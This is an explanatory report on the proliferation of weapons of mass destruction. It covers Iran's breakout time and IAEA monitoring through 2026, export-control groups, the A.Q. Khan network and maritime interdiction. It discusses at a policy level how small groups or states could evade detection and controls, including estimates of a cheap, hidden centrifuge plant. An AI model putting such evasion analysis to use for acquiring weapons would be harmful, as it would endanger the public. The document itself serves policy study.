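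In case A, where the weapon needs a scarce material, a group has to find a thief or a seller. It is most likely to be caught at this step, because the seller may be an undercover police officer and the owner may notice the loss. Foreign intelligence still matters a lot here, since the material may come from another country.

In case B, where the weapon needs traceable goods or services, a group's order would be much less conspicuous than Iraq's 39 tonnes. A supplier that became suspicious would normally call the police.

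In case C, where ordinary goods are enough, services would have to rely on what plotters say, whom they recruit and who informs on them. If someone works alone and tells nobody, there may be no sign before an attack.

Finding small groups is mostly work for police and domestic security services, which have local contacts and can question neighbours, search flats and arrest people. Foreign intelligence services usually can't do these things. American law, for example, gives the CIA no police powers and no internal security role. But police generally work under tighter rules at home than spies do abroad. They often need a warrant or a specific suspicion before they can read someone's messages, and they need evidence that will stand up in court. These limits protect the many innocent people on any long list of suspects, but they also mean that police may have to wait for a tip.

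Sokolski's point about states is probably reversed for small groups. Governments that found a reactor in time often struggled to decide what to do about it. A government that finds a small group on its own territory can arrest its members, so the difficulty is finding them. If the group is abroad, a foreign service may find it first, but the arrests still depend on the government there.

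## What is breakout time, and why are policies built around it?

Finding a secret program helps other governments only if they still have time to stop it. For nuclear weapons, they usually judge this by breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapon-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. Most published estimates are for uranium, which is weapon-grade at about 90% uranium-235.

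Warning time is the time between when a move toward a weapon is detected and when the weapon is finished. It can be longer than breakout time, because the state still has to turn the fissile material into a working bomb, or shorter, because the move may go unnoticed at first.

Building a weapon that can reach a target takes longer still. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at probably less than a week. The next month, CNN reported that American intelligence thought Iran was up to three years away from being able to build and deliver a bomb. Both estimates could be right, because the one-week figure covers only producing the uranium.

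A simple sum connects these times:

**Warning time = breakout time + time to finish the weapon − time before anyone notices**

If breakout takes 12 months, finishing the weapon takes another six, and nobody notices for the first month, the warning time is 17 months. If breakout takes a week, the warning time falls to a little over five months.

Many planners leave out the time needed to finish the weapon, because a state can do that work in small workshops that are hard to find. The enrichment plant is a large, known target, but the uranium can be moved out of it. If only breakout time is counted, the 12-month breakout gives 11 months' warning. With the one-week breakout, the state has its material about three weeks before anyone notices.

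### Why uranium at 60% is nearly weapon-grade

A state's breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium it has, how highly enriched that uranium is and how fast its plants can enrich it further. The percentages are misleading, because uranium enriched to 60% has already had far more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%.

Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 5%, which is typical of power reactor fuel, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms. It then has to remove another 105 to reach 20%, another 23 to reach 60%, and only about four more to reach 90%.

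Real plants also lose some uranium-235, and the work isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but published estimates show the same pattern. By those estimates, a state has done roughly 70% of the work at 5% enrichment, about 90% at 20% and more than 95% at 60%. A stock at 60% therefore shortens breakout much more than a larger stock of reactor fuel does.

### The one-year target

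In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. American officials thought Iran was then two to three months from having enough material for a bomb, and they wanted to lengthen that time to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years.

They achieved this by limiting all three things that determine breakout time. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of it, and had to take about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of service. Inspectors could visit its main enrichment plant daily, so they would probably have noticed a violation quickly.

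One year was a political judgment about how long governments would need to confirm a violation, consult their allies, restore sanctions and, if all that failed, bomb the plants. But it gave the negotiators a common measure based on things that could be verified, unlike a country's intentions. They could use it to work out how much smaller the stock of enriched uranium had to be if they allowed a few more centrifuges.

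The target also had an end date. The UN Security Council resolution endorsing the deal was to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Some limits would have lasted longer, but President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that by years 13 to 15 the breakout time might shrink almost to zero as Iran installed better centrifuges.

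President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then exceeded them in steps. In November 2019 the IAEA confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium at its underground Fordow plant, which the deal forbade, as tportal's *Pronađene čestice uranija na neprijavljenoj lokaciji u Iranu* reported. Iran enriched uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. American officials' estimates of its breakout time fell as a result.

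| When | Official US estimate of Iran's breakout time |
|---|---|
| Before the 2015 deal | Two to three months |
| While Iran kept to the deal | About one year |
| February 2023 | About 12 days |
| July 2024 | One to two weeks |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week |

These are calculations of what Iran's known plants could have done if everything had worked, and nobody has tested them.

### The last measured stock

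The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June, has the most precise figures for Iran's uranium. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%.

At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. Dividing by the significant quantity of 25 kg gives the IAEA's figure of ten bombs. Iran also had 6,024 kg enriched to up to 5%, which contained up to 301 kg of uranium-235. But the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is three times as large, so this stock counts as only four bombs' worth, and Iran would need much longer to make bombs from it.

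IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi has stressed that having enough material for ten bombs doesn't mean Iran has a bomb, according to *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). But *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (The Korea Times, 2026), a Reuters summary, notes that no other country has enriched uranium to Iran's level without producing nuclear weapons.

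On 18 November 2026, Grossi said the IAEA had lost track of the 440 kg of uranium about 18 months earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of it and estimated the other 8 kg, about a fifth of a bomb's worth, partly from the plants' operating records. Some press accounts wrongly say that nobody has verified the 440 kg for five years. The mistake probably comes from Grossi's remark, reported in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), that the wider safeguards dispute has lasted more than five years. Inspectors have also been shut out of Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

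### From a short breakout time to an unknown one

In June 2025, Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a bomb, and over 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged its three known operating enrichment plants. The IAEA said at the time that it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program.

The attacks probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, since The Korea Times reports that Iran isn't known to be enriching uranium now. But they also made it impossible to calculate, because nobody outside Iran can say how much uranium survived, how many working centrifuges Iran has or where they are. In March 2026 Grossi thought slightly more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium, nearly five bombs' worth, was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. The breakout time could be weeks if Iran can reach that uranium and has a working enrichment plant, but it could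 be much longer if the uranium is buried and the centrifuges are wrecked.

Diplomats twice came close to restoring inspections. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting the damaged sites. Later that month the UN reimposed its old sanctions at the request of European powers, partly because Iran hadn't accounted for the stockpile, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran stopped carrying out the agreement and formally ended it in November.

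On 26 February 2026 Grossi attended American-Iranian talks in Geneva. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its remaining inspections. The IAEA saw from satellite images that the attacks had damaged the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor.

The second attempt was a memorandum that Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June. The IAEA's November report, in a Persian version published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, says that under the memorandum a final deal was to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, including by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Dilution would have lengthened breakout time, because Iran would have had to enrich the uranium again.

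A week later Grossi insisted that inspections of the bombed plants would follow, but Iran denied agreeing to them, according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. Inspectors have since returned to Bushehr, but not to the enrichment plants.

In September, the Board referred Iran for the first time in 20 years. On 27 October, Grossi told the Security Council that his inspectors had been ready to return for months, and he suggested revisiting the Cairo agreement. He also said that watching sites from outside couldn't replace access to them, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk.

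In his November report, Grossi singled out the Isfahan enrichment plant, which the IAEA can't locate. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, so it may be close to the most valuable part of the stock.

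Inspectors might have known about the plant much earlier if Iran had followed a rule called modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The original rule asked for notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped applying the modified rule in February 2021, although the IAEA says Iran had no right to.

There was no progress by the end of November. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA couldn't demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

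### What a breakout estimate needs

An estimate of breakout time is useful only if governments know the state's starting stock. Since June 2025, governments have had only an out-of-date figure for Iran.

Somebody also has to be able to act within the breakout time. Grossi reported on Iran's undeclared nuclear work on 31 May 2025, and the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. Those 12 days were quick for an international organization, but longer than American intelligence's estimate of Iran's breakout time at the time of the finding. The referral to the Security Council took another 15 months.

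When breakout takes a year, governments can wait for evidence that a state has decided to build a bomb. If it takes only a week, that evidence would probably come too late, so they are tempted to attack before the state has decided. A short breakout time therefore makes war more likely even if the state never intends to build a bomb. The June 2025 attacks on Iran fit this pattern. Iran's breakout time was short, but the IAEA had found no evidence of a current weapons program.

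Policies built around breakout time also depend on governments having only a few countries to watch at once. Before the strikes, monitoring Iran under the 2015 deal and the Additional Protocol cost the IAEA €10.4 million a year (IAEA, 2025). Monitoring ten such countries would cost €104 million, more than half of what the IAEA spent on all its safeguards in 2023. Military responses are even harder to extend to many countries. US and allied forces have fired at least 1,000 Patriot interceptors in the 2026 war against one adversary, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month*. That is about a year and a half of production, since factories make about 650 a year.

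### Is it the right thing to measure?

Critics argue that breakout time measures the route a government is least likely to take. A state that wanted a bomb would have little reason to make it in a plant monitored by IAEA cameras if it could build a secret one. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran would probably use a secret plant. In September 2026 a new report raised alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). Estimates based on what Natanz and Fordow could produce leave out sites like Pickaxe Mountain.

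Defenders reply that limits on declared plants also make the secret route harder. If a state has no stock of 60% uranium to divert, a hidden plant would have to do all the enrichment itself. The 2015 deal also covered uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so Iran would have needed a second, secret supply of uranium and parts. This is a good defense of the deal but a weaker defense of the breakout figure, which doesn't account for most of these protections.

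The other criticism is that breakout time doesn't measure intent. A country can spend years a week away from a bomb's worth of uranium without deciding to build a bomb. Japan has had tonnes of separated plutonium for decades, and few governments treat it as an emergency. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* (2025) found clear evidence in the agency's report that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations in the past, but none of a current illicit program. A government that looked only at breakout time would miss that difference. It might also exaggerate the danger, because a state would have little reason to risk being attacked for a single untested bomb.

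The usual reason given for building policies around breakout time is that a government's intentions can change faster than its centrifuge capacity, and outsiders are bad at reading those intentions, as India showed twice. Breakout time is an estimate of how long others would have to respond if a government decided to build a weapon, not a prediction that it will.

That answer is persuasive as long as people use the number for planning, such as deciding how often inspectors should visit and which limits are worth negotiating. But the number is a poor guide to whether a country is building a weapon, so it isn't by itself a good reason to bomb that country. Policy still depends on it. In October 2026 Vice President JD Vance said that Iran had to make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity to end the war.

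### Groups without a starting point

Nobody can calculate a breakout time for a small group that has declared nothing. For Iran before the strikes, analysts could start from a known stock of enriched uranium and known enrichment plants. They don't know what an undeclared group has, what it can do or when it started. If its weapon is based on a new discovery, they may not know what building it requires, so they couldn't judge how close the group was even with a full list of its possessions.

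In case A, a group that steals enough weapon-grade material skips the stage that breakout time measures. It still needs time to build the bomb, but the warning time starts only when someone notices the theft.

In case B, a supplier can create a small, certain delay. For example, a DNA company can hold every suspicious order for two weeks while it checks the customer. But the company doesn't know whether the order is the group's first purchase or its last, so it can't tell the police how long they have to act.

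In case C, the first sign may be the attack, and the warning time would then be zero.

Even if the police knew when each group would have its weapon, there could be too many groups to stop in time. Suppose the police have two teams that each handle one group at a time, a case takes two months, and every group is six months from having its weapon. The teams can deal with six groups before time runs out, so if 20 start together, 14 get their weapons. If the groups start at different times, the teams can keep up with 12 a year, and any more add to a backlog.

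Many groups could well start at the same time. States start their weapons programs at different times, for their own reasons, but if someone published an easy way to make a weapon, every group that wanted one could begin that week. The police would have to decide which groups to stop first without knowing which were closest to finishing.

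## How much do export-control groups slow a weapons program?

Analysts calculate breakout time from the plants a country already has. Export controls work earlier, while the country is still trying to get the equipment for those plants.

Four informal groups of exporting governments coordinate export controls. The two that matter most here are the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods. The other two cover missiles and conventional arms.

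### From a common list to a licence

The members of a supplier group agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each government writes the lists into its own law. The group itself can't license, search or punish anyone. A company that wants to export a listed item has to ask its own government for a licence. Officials consider who the buyer is, what the item is supposedly for and whether somebody might resell it.

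Suppose a trading company orders a large fermenter, which can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, from a firm in Germany. German officials suspect that the buyer is a front and refuse the licence. They send the other members of their export-control group a confidential notice of the denial. If the buyer tries an Italian firm next, Italian officials can see that Germany refused. Members also promise not to undercut each other, so Italy would normally consult Germany before approving the same sale. Without that promise, a refusal would mostly send the order to a competitor.

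Most goods aren't on any list, so members also rely on catch-all clauses, which let a government block the export of an unlisted item if it suspects the buyer wants it for a weapon. A smuggler's order for a pump that falls just short of the listed specification can still be blocked, but only if somebody suspects what it is for.

The groups decide by consensus, so a single government can block an addition to a control list. In 2024 the European Commission cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group for conventional arms, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The EU has since added some of these items, such as quantum computers, to its own list. The Australia Group, the only one of the four without Russia, has also been the most consistent at agreeing on changes to its lists, according to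 Brockmann's *The Australia Group at 40* (2025).

Even after the members agree on a change, it takes time to become law. In September 2026 the European Commission adopted changes that the supplier groups had agreed in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*. The new list took effect on 20 November. If the Australia Group agreed to control an item in July 2025, EU law didn't require a licence for it until sixteen months later, though a member country could have required one sooner.

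### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

After India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters negotiated common conditions for nuclear sales, which they published in 1978. Their group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 member governments, including Russia and China.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two lists. The first contains items made specially for nuclear work, such as reactors, fuel and centrifuge parts. Members call it the trigger list because selling anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country. The second contains dual-use goods such as precision machine tools and high-strength metals. Members added it in 1992, after inspectors found how much of Iraq's secret program relied on industrial equipment from Western companies.

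### The Australia Group

During the Iran–Iraq war, a UN investigation of chemical attacks showed that several Western countries had supplied chemicals and equipment for the weapons. Fifteen governments founded the Australia Group in 1985 to stop their own companies from supplying such weapons programs again. A few years later, a network of Western suppliers helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and members then tightened their controls considerably. They extended the rules to biological weapons in 1991 and later to terrorists.

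The group has five lists, covering ingredients for chemical weapons, chemical equipment, biological equipment, human and animal diseases and toxins, and plant diseases. In 2005, C&EN's *Chemicals, Biologics Export Controls Beefed up* counted more than 50 chemicals and more than 100 pathogens and toxins on them. Until that year, the United States required licences for the listed items only if they were going to certain countries of concern. It then extended the requirement to every destination, which made it harder to buy them through a company in a friendly country.

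Membership has grown to 42 countries and the EU, but only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. Other governments can adopt the rules without joining, as Kazakhstan formally did in 2015 and Albania and Montenegro did in 2025.

The Australia Group (2025) reported that its members added items to its control lists at a July 2025 plenary in Sydney, in response to "emerging threats". Their experts discussed new ways of producing chemicals, the growing overlap between chemistry and biology, research that others could misuse, and artificial intelligence, which they noted had both benefits and risks. The Australia Group (2026) met again in Paris the following June, updated the lists and described the technical discussions in almost the same words. The group keeps these discussions confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether its members have a plan for AI or have only agreed to keep talking about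 it.

In both years, members named Russia, Iran and North Korea as concerns. They did not mention terrorism in either statement, although the group's guidelines cover it. Members also called for strict controls on exports of chloropicrin, a choking agent that farmers use to treat soil, because of its alleged use against Ukraine. Russia, which Ukraine's allies accuse of using it, has a large chemical industry, so export licensing by other countries would probably have little effect on its supply.

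### What the Khan network got past the controls

Khan built his network in the 1970s to buy centrifuge parts and materials from foreign companies, because Pakistan's industry was too weak to make centrifuges unaided. In the late 1980s he began selling as well. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, reconstruct the sales from IAEA reports, police files and captured documents.

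| Customer | When | What the network sold or offered |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | From 1987 | Centrifuge designs and samples, then two containers of older machines in the mid-1990s |
| Iraq | 1990 | An offer of a bomb design and help with enrichment, which Iraq apparently never took up |
| Libya | 1997–2003 | 220 older centrifuges, bomb drawings and an order for 10,000 newer machines |
| North Korea | Late 1990s onward | Centrifuge parts and know-how, though details are scarce |

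Libya ordered a complete plant that could have enriched enough uranium for more than ten bombs a year. Each of the plant's 10,000 centrifuges had about 100 different components, so the network needed roughly a million parts. The network had many of them made in Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa. Many of the suppliers didn't know what the parts were for.

Malaysia wasn't in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its officials had little experience of such orders. But Turkey and South Africa were members, and this made the smuggling easier because companies there could buy from other member countries with essentially no checks on how they would use the goods. Their own governments didn't properly enforce the rules they had accepted. Most of the machine tools for Libya's workshop came from Europe. Some weren't on the dual-use list, but they were good enough for people who had detailed manufacturing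 instructions. The network sent most of the goods through Dubai's free-trade zone, where officials checked little.

Khan sold nuclear technology for about sixteen years, until 2003, although American intelligence had been watching him since the late 1970s. His network lasted so long partly because the United States had other priorities in Pakistan and was unwilling or unable to show the Pakistani government enough proof to force it to act.

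The Nuclear Suppliers Group responded in May 2004 by agreeing that every member should have a catch-all clause. It was reluctant to admit more countries because many existing members couldn't yet carry out the controls they had promised.

Braun and Chyba (2004) argued in *Proliferation Rings* that export controls in the richer countries would eventually become irrelevant if developing countries learned to make more of what they needed and traded it among themselves. North Korea, for example, had given Pakistan plans for a missile, and Pakistan's laboratory reportedly sent back centrifuge designs and parts.

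### Could most countries do without imports?

The physicist R. Scott Kemp argued that most governments don't need a foreign supplier. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined the history of gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest, in twenty countries. He concluded that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. More than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently, according to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with him. In Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he called it "misguided" to believe that most countries' ability to build a bomb depends on imported equipment.

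A centrifuge plant can also be much smaller than America's wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which covered 44 acres and employed 12,000 people at its peak. Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. In a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, he writes that it would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. The former British diplomat Peter Jenkins, summarizing the study, says there is little risk of anyone detecting such a plant from a distance.

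*Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) presents the evidence that most directly conflicts with Kemp's. It finds that roughly two dozen countries pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years, and that almost all of them relied heavily on foreign supplies.

Both findings can be true, because they describe different sets of countries. Kemp counted centrifuge programs, including some in countries with strong industries that never built a bomb, such as Italy and Sweden. Albright and colleagues counted countries that wanted nuclear weapons, many of which had much weaker industries. They also recorded what these countries bought, which doesn't show what the countries could have made themselves. A government in a hurry may import a part it could make because importing looks easier.

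Importing may not have been quicker, since by an estimate Montgomery cites, Pakistan's copied design took longer to finish than simpler home-grown ones. If so, some of the delay that people credit to export controls came from choosing too ambitious a design.

Kemp says countries still face one barrier, running a research program, and he thinks poor organization held back Libya and possibly Iraq. A 1960 study by American officials, described by the National Security Archive, estimated that a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and help from a more advanced country to build a centrifuge plant. Kemp argues that manufacturing has improved so much since then that the tools are no longer the difficult part. He is probably right about a patient government with competent engineers. Export controls still have a smaller but important role against governments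 that are impatient or badly organized.

### Delay, cost and warning

Libya shows how much trouble a buyer can have when it depends on one supplier. After six years as Khan's customer, it had boxes of parts but not enough to assemble a single centrifuge of the newer type it had ordered. Khan's network hadn't delivered any of the main rotating tubes for that order. The network had sent two of the newer machines in 2000, but one lacked the coating needed to work with uranium gas. Libya couldn't take the network to court or easily switch to another seller.

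Pakistan still depended on foreign spare parts and special materials in 2006, two decades after it had learned to enrich uranium. The managers of Iraq's centrifuge program in the late 1980s also knew they would need foreign help and planned their purchases around it, as described in exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*.

Fear of being caught can also slow a weapons program. When Khan's middleman approached Iraqi intelligence in October 1990, Iraq's nuclear officials suspected a sting. They asked for a sample before going further and later told inspectors that none had come. The Gulf War began three months after the offer, so they may have run out of time, but a legitimate seller of the same goods wouldn't have aroused that suspicion.

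Nobody has a reliable figure for how many years export controls add to a program, because governments keep most refusals secret and nobody can rerun a program's history without the controls. Estimates could vary widely depending on how a program orders its foreign items. Suppose it needs ten, and buying through front companies adds six months to each order. The program loses six months if its managers place all ten orders at once, but five years if they have to test each item before they know what to order next.

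Controls also help governments discover a program. Albright and colleagues recommend that governments keep watch lists of the goods a centrifuge plant needs, because an unusual combination of orders can reveal what the buyer is building. Companies can report suspicious inquiries, and officials can warn companies about a particular buyer or set up a sting.

Reporting suspicious orders works best against a buyer who needs many items. If each order has a small, independent chance of being reported, the chance that at least one is reported rises with the number of orders.

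| Number of orders | Chance of at least one report, if each order has a 1% chance | Chance of at least one report, if each order has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 87% | Almost certain |

A state equipping an enrichment plant might place hundreds of orders and would have trouble keeping all of them secret. But officials who learn of an order can still misjudge what the goods are for, as they did with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

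Stricter controls could also make programs harder to detect. If a government can't buy parts abroad, it may learn to make them at home, as Kemp expects, leaving no foreign orders to report.

### The listing problem

Officials can put something on a control list only if they know it exists and can describe it. They list chemicals and diseases by name and machines by their technical specifications. With a new technology, they may not yet know which specifications matter. Brockmann adds that governments also want to support the research and are reluctant to lose business before they agree on how dangerous the technology is. Many governments therefore prefer to talk to companies and universities first, and use catch-all clauses when a particular export worries them.

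The Novichok nerve agents show how long it can take to add a known weapon to a control list. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet program, revealed in 1992 that his country had developed a new kind of nerve agent. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't add these agents to the treaty's own lists until 2019, the year after attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The treaty already banned them as weapons, because it bans any toxic chemical used for that purpose, but until then its reporting and inspection rules for listed chemicals didn't apply to them.

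For a destructive discovery, the delay begins even earlier, because somebody has to make the discovery and tell a government. If that person wants to use it, the first report may come after an attack.

If someone discovered that an ordinary chemical could be used to make weapons and reported it responsibly, the supplier groups would have trouble controlling the chemical without revealing the discovery. They publish their lists so that companies know what needs a licence and other countries can copy the rules. Adding the chemical would therefore show weapons-makers that it was worth investigating. Members could instead control it quietly through catch-all clauses, which cover unlisted goods, but then most sellers wouldn't know to look out for it.

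Catch-all clauses legally cover a new discovery, since they don't depend on a list. In practice, officials would have to suspect the buyer to apply them, because nothing about the goods would raise concern.

### Files and know-how

Customs inspections don't catch designs sent by email. Export-control officials use the term "intangible transfer" for sending a design file abroad, giving a foreign colleague access to it, or teaching the skill in person. American officials worried about this as early as 1960. West Germany was then openly running the world's most advanced centrifuge program, so staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended keeping centrifuge research secret.

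Albright and Hinderstein think Khan's collection of designs and manufacturing manuals was the key to his success. Libya also received drawings of about 95% of a nuclear weapon, which it reportedly gave to inspectors in two shopping bags. Investigators seized machines and centrifuge parts when the network collapsed, but they could not be sure they had found every copy of the designs. Albright and Hinderstein warned that the remaining copies could become the basis of another network.

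In most countries that belong to the supplier groups, a company needs a licence to email controlled technology abroad, just as it would to ship a controlled machine. The rules generally exempt published information and basic scientific research. Controls on other transfers depend largely on the sender, because a licensing office usually learns about a transfer only when somebody applies for a licence. A university researcher who shares a protocol with a partner overseas may not realize that this counts as an export.

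Brockmann, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2025, finds that concern about chemical and biological weapons has shifted toward transfers of this kind, including those through international scientific cooperation. He argues that the Australia Group should explain the limits of control lists more openly and make more use of controls that don't depend on them. The group hasn't had a major reform in ten years, and Australia provides its permanent chair and runs its small secretariat.

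*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), also published by SIPRI, reports that the growth of biotechnology has increased the number of transfers that need control, particularly transfers of software and technology. Licensing offices need more resources to keep up, and companies and universities have to follow rules that keep changing.

Some are trying AI to cope. Smith and colleagues find that a general-purpose chatbot often misjudges whether a product is on the control lists, even when given the lists. The rules contain layers of conditions and exceptions, so the chatbot may flag a harmless item or miss a controlled one. The team sees more promise in tools that ask a researcher a series of questions and pass doubtful cases to a specialist. South Korea uses a purpose-built system to help sort large numbers of nuclear items. Officials still make the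 final decision, so AI may save them time on easy cases without helping much with unfamiliar ones.

### Buying without crossing a border

An export licence applies when goods leave a country, so a small group that buys from a company in its own country usually doesn't need one, whatever it plans to do with the goods. States seeking weapons have often had to buy abroad because their own industries couldn't supply them, but a group in a rich industrial country may find most of what it needs there.

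In case A, where the weapon needs a scarce material, export controls don't directly prevent theft. They still help indirectly, because fewer enrichment and reprocessing plants mean fewer places to steal from. A rich sect or criminal organization might be able to afford its own plant at Kemp's figure of $20 million, but it would also need dozens of skilled staff, several tonnes of uranium and years without interruption. That is far beyond a group with laboratory-scale resources. A supplier like Khan could shorten the work. In 2006, investigators still didn't know whether members of his network had offered nuclear help to terrorists in Afghanistan.

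Supplier groups are most useful in case B if the necessary goods are made only abroad. Even then, a small group might place just two orders, which gives a 10% chance of a report under the more optimistic figure in the table. Notices of past refusals help officials recognize a government's regular buying agents, but a new group has no record. Governments would also need rules for domestic sales, such as checks on who orders DNA.

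In Case C, licensing officials have no goods to control. They could treat the instructions as controlled technology if they knew about them, but members of a group in one city can share a file without exporting it. If somebody publishes the instructions, the usual exemption for public information applies, and a government would need a different law to restrict them.

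## What can be stopped in transit?

A buyer who gets past export controls still has to move the goods, and governments can try to intercept them on the way. This is harder at sea than on land, because a ship on the open ocean is mainly under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies. A navy that suspects a ship of carrying missile parts usually can't stop and search it without that country's permission.

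### The So San

In December 2002 the United States tracked a freighter, the So San, from shortly after it left a North Korean port. Spanish warships stopped it in the Arabian Sea on 9 December at Washington's request (Kerr, 2003, *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles*). The manifest listed 40,000 sacks of cement, according to ASIL's *Boarding of North Korean Vessel on the High Seas*. Under the sacks, the boarding party found 15 Scud missiles and 15 conventional warheads.

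The Americans justified the boarding by saying that the ship flew no flag and its name was obscured. But it was registered in Cambodia, and accounts differ on whether it was flying a Cambodian flag (Ahlström 2005, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*).

The cargo was a bigger problem, because no international law forbade North Korea to sell the missiles or Yemen to buy them. Yemen protested that it had bought them for its own defense. The White House said it lacked "clear authority to seize the shipment" and released the ship, which reached Yemen five days after the boarding. Friedman (2003) writes in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* that the Spanish complained that their sailors had risked their lives for nothing. The law may not have been the only reason for the release, since Yemen was also helping the United States against terrorism.

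### An activity without an organization

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Krakow on 31 May 2003, and ten other countries initially joined the United States. That September they issued a Statement of Interdiction Principles. The statement, published in the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Proliferation Security Initiative and Interdiction Principles* (2003), covers shipments to and from "states and non-state actors of proliferation concern", so it applies to small groups as well as states.

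Governments that endorse the principles of the Proliferation Security Initiative make nonbinding commitments to share information, strengthen their own laws and "seriously consider" letting other countries search ships that fly their flags. The Initiative has no secretariat or budget of its own, and experts from 21 countries plan its exercises, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018).

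By November 2024, 116 states had endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative, according to its *Endorsing States List* (2024). They include Yemen and Libya, as well as Malaysia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, where Khan's network had workshops or shipped its goods. China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea are not on the list.

The Proliferation Security Initiative gave nobody new legal powers. The Congressional Research Service says it isn't clear that the So San case would have ended differently if the Initiative had already existed.

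### Who may board a ship

| Where the ship is | Who may search it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| In port | The country the port belongs to | It can seize only what its own laws allow |
| Within 12 nautical miles of a coast | The coastal state, in some circumstances | Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" |
| On the high seas | The flag state, or others with its consent | Without consent, only a few grounds, such as piracy or having no nationality |
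| Anywhere, if it is a warship or on non-commercial government service | Only its own government | Other states can't search it at all |

International law doesn't allow a state to board a foreign ship on the high seas without consent just because it is carrying weapons of mass destruction. Officials therefore prefer to wait until the ship enters a port, where they can use customs or safety rules as grounds to search it. Government ships and aircraft are exempt even from these searches. In 2002 a Pakistani military plane reportedly picked up missile parts in North Korea, and members of the Proliferation Security Initiative would have had no legal right to intercept it.

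Many shipowners register their vessels in countries with low taxes and light rules, so the flag state is often a small country with little connection to the cargo. Between 2004 and 2010 the United States signed boarding agreements with 11 such registries, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, the three largest by tonnage in 2018. The flag state typically has two hours to refuse an American request to board. But permission to board doesn't necessarily include permission to take the cargo.

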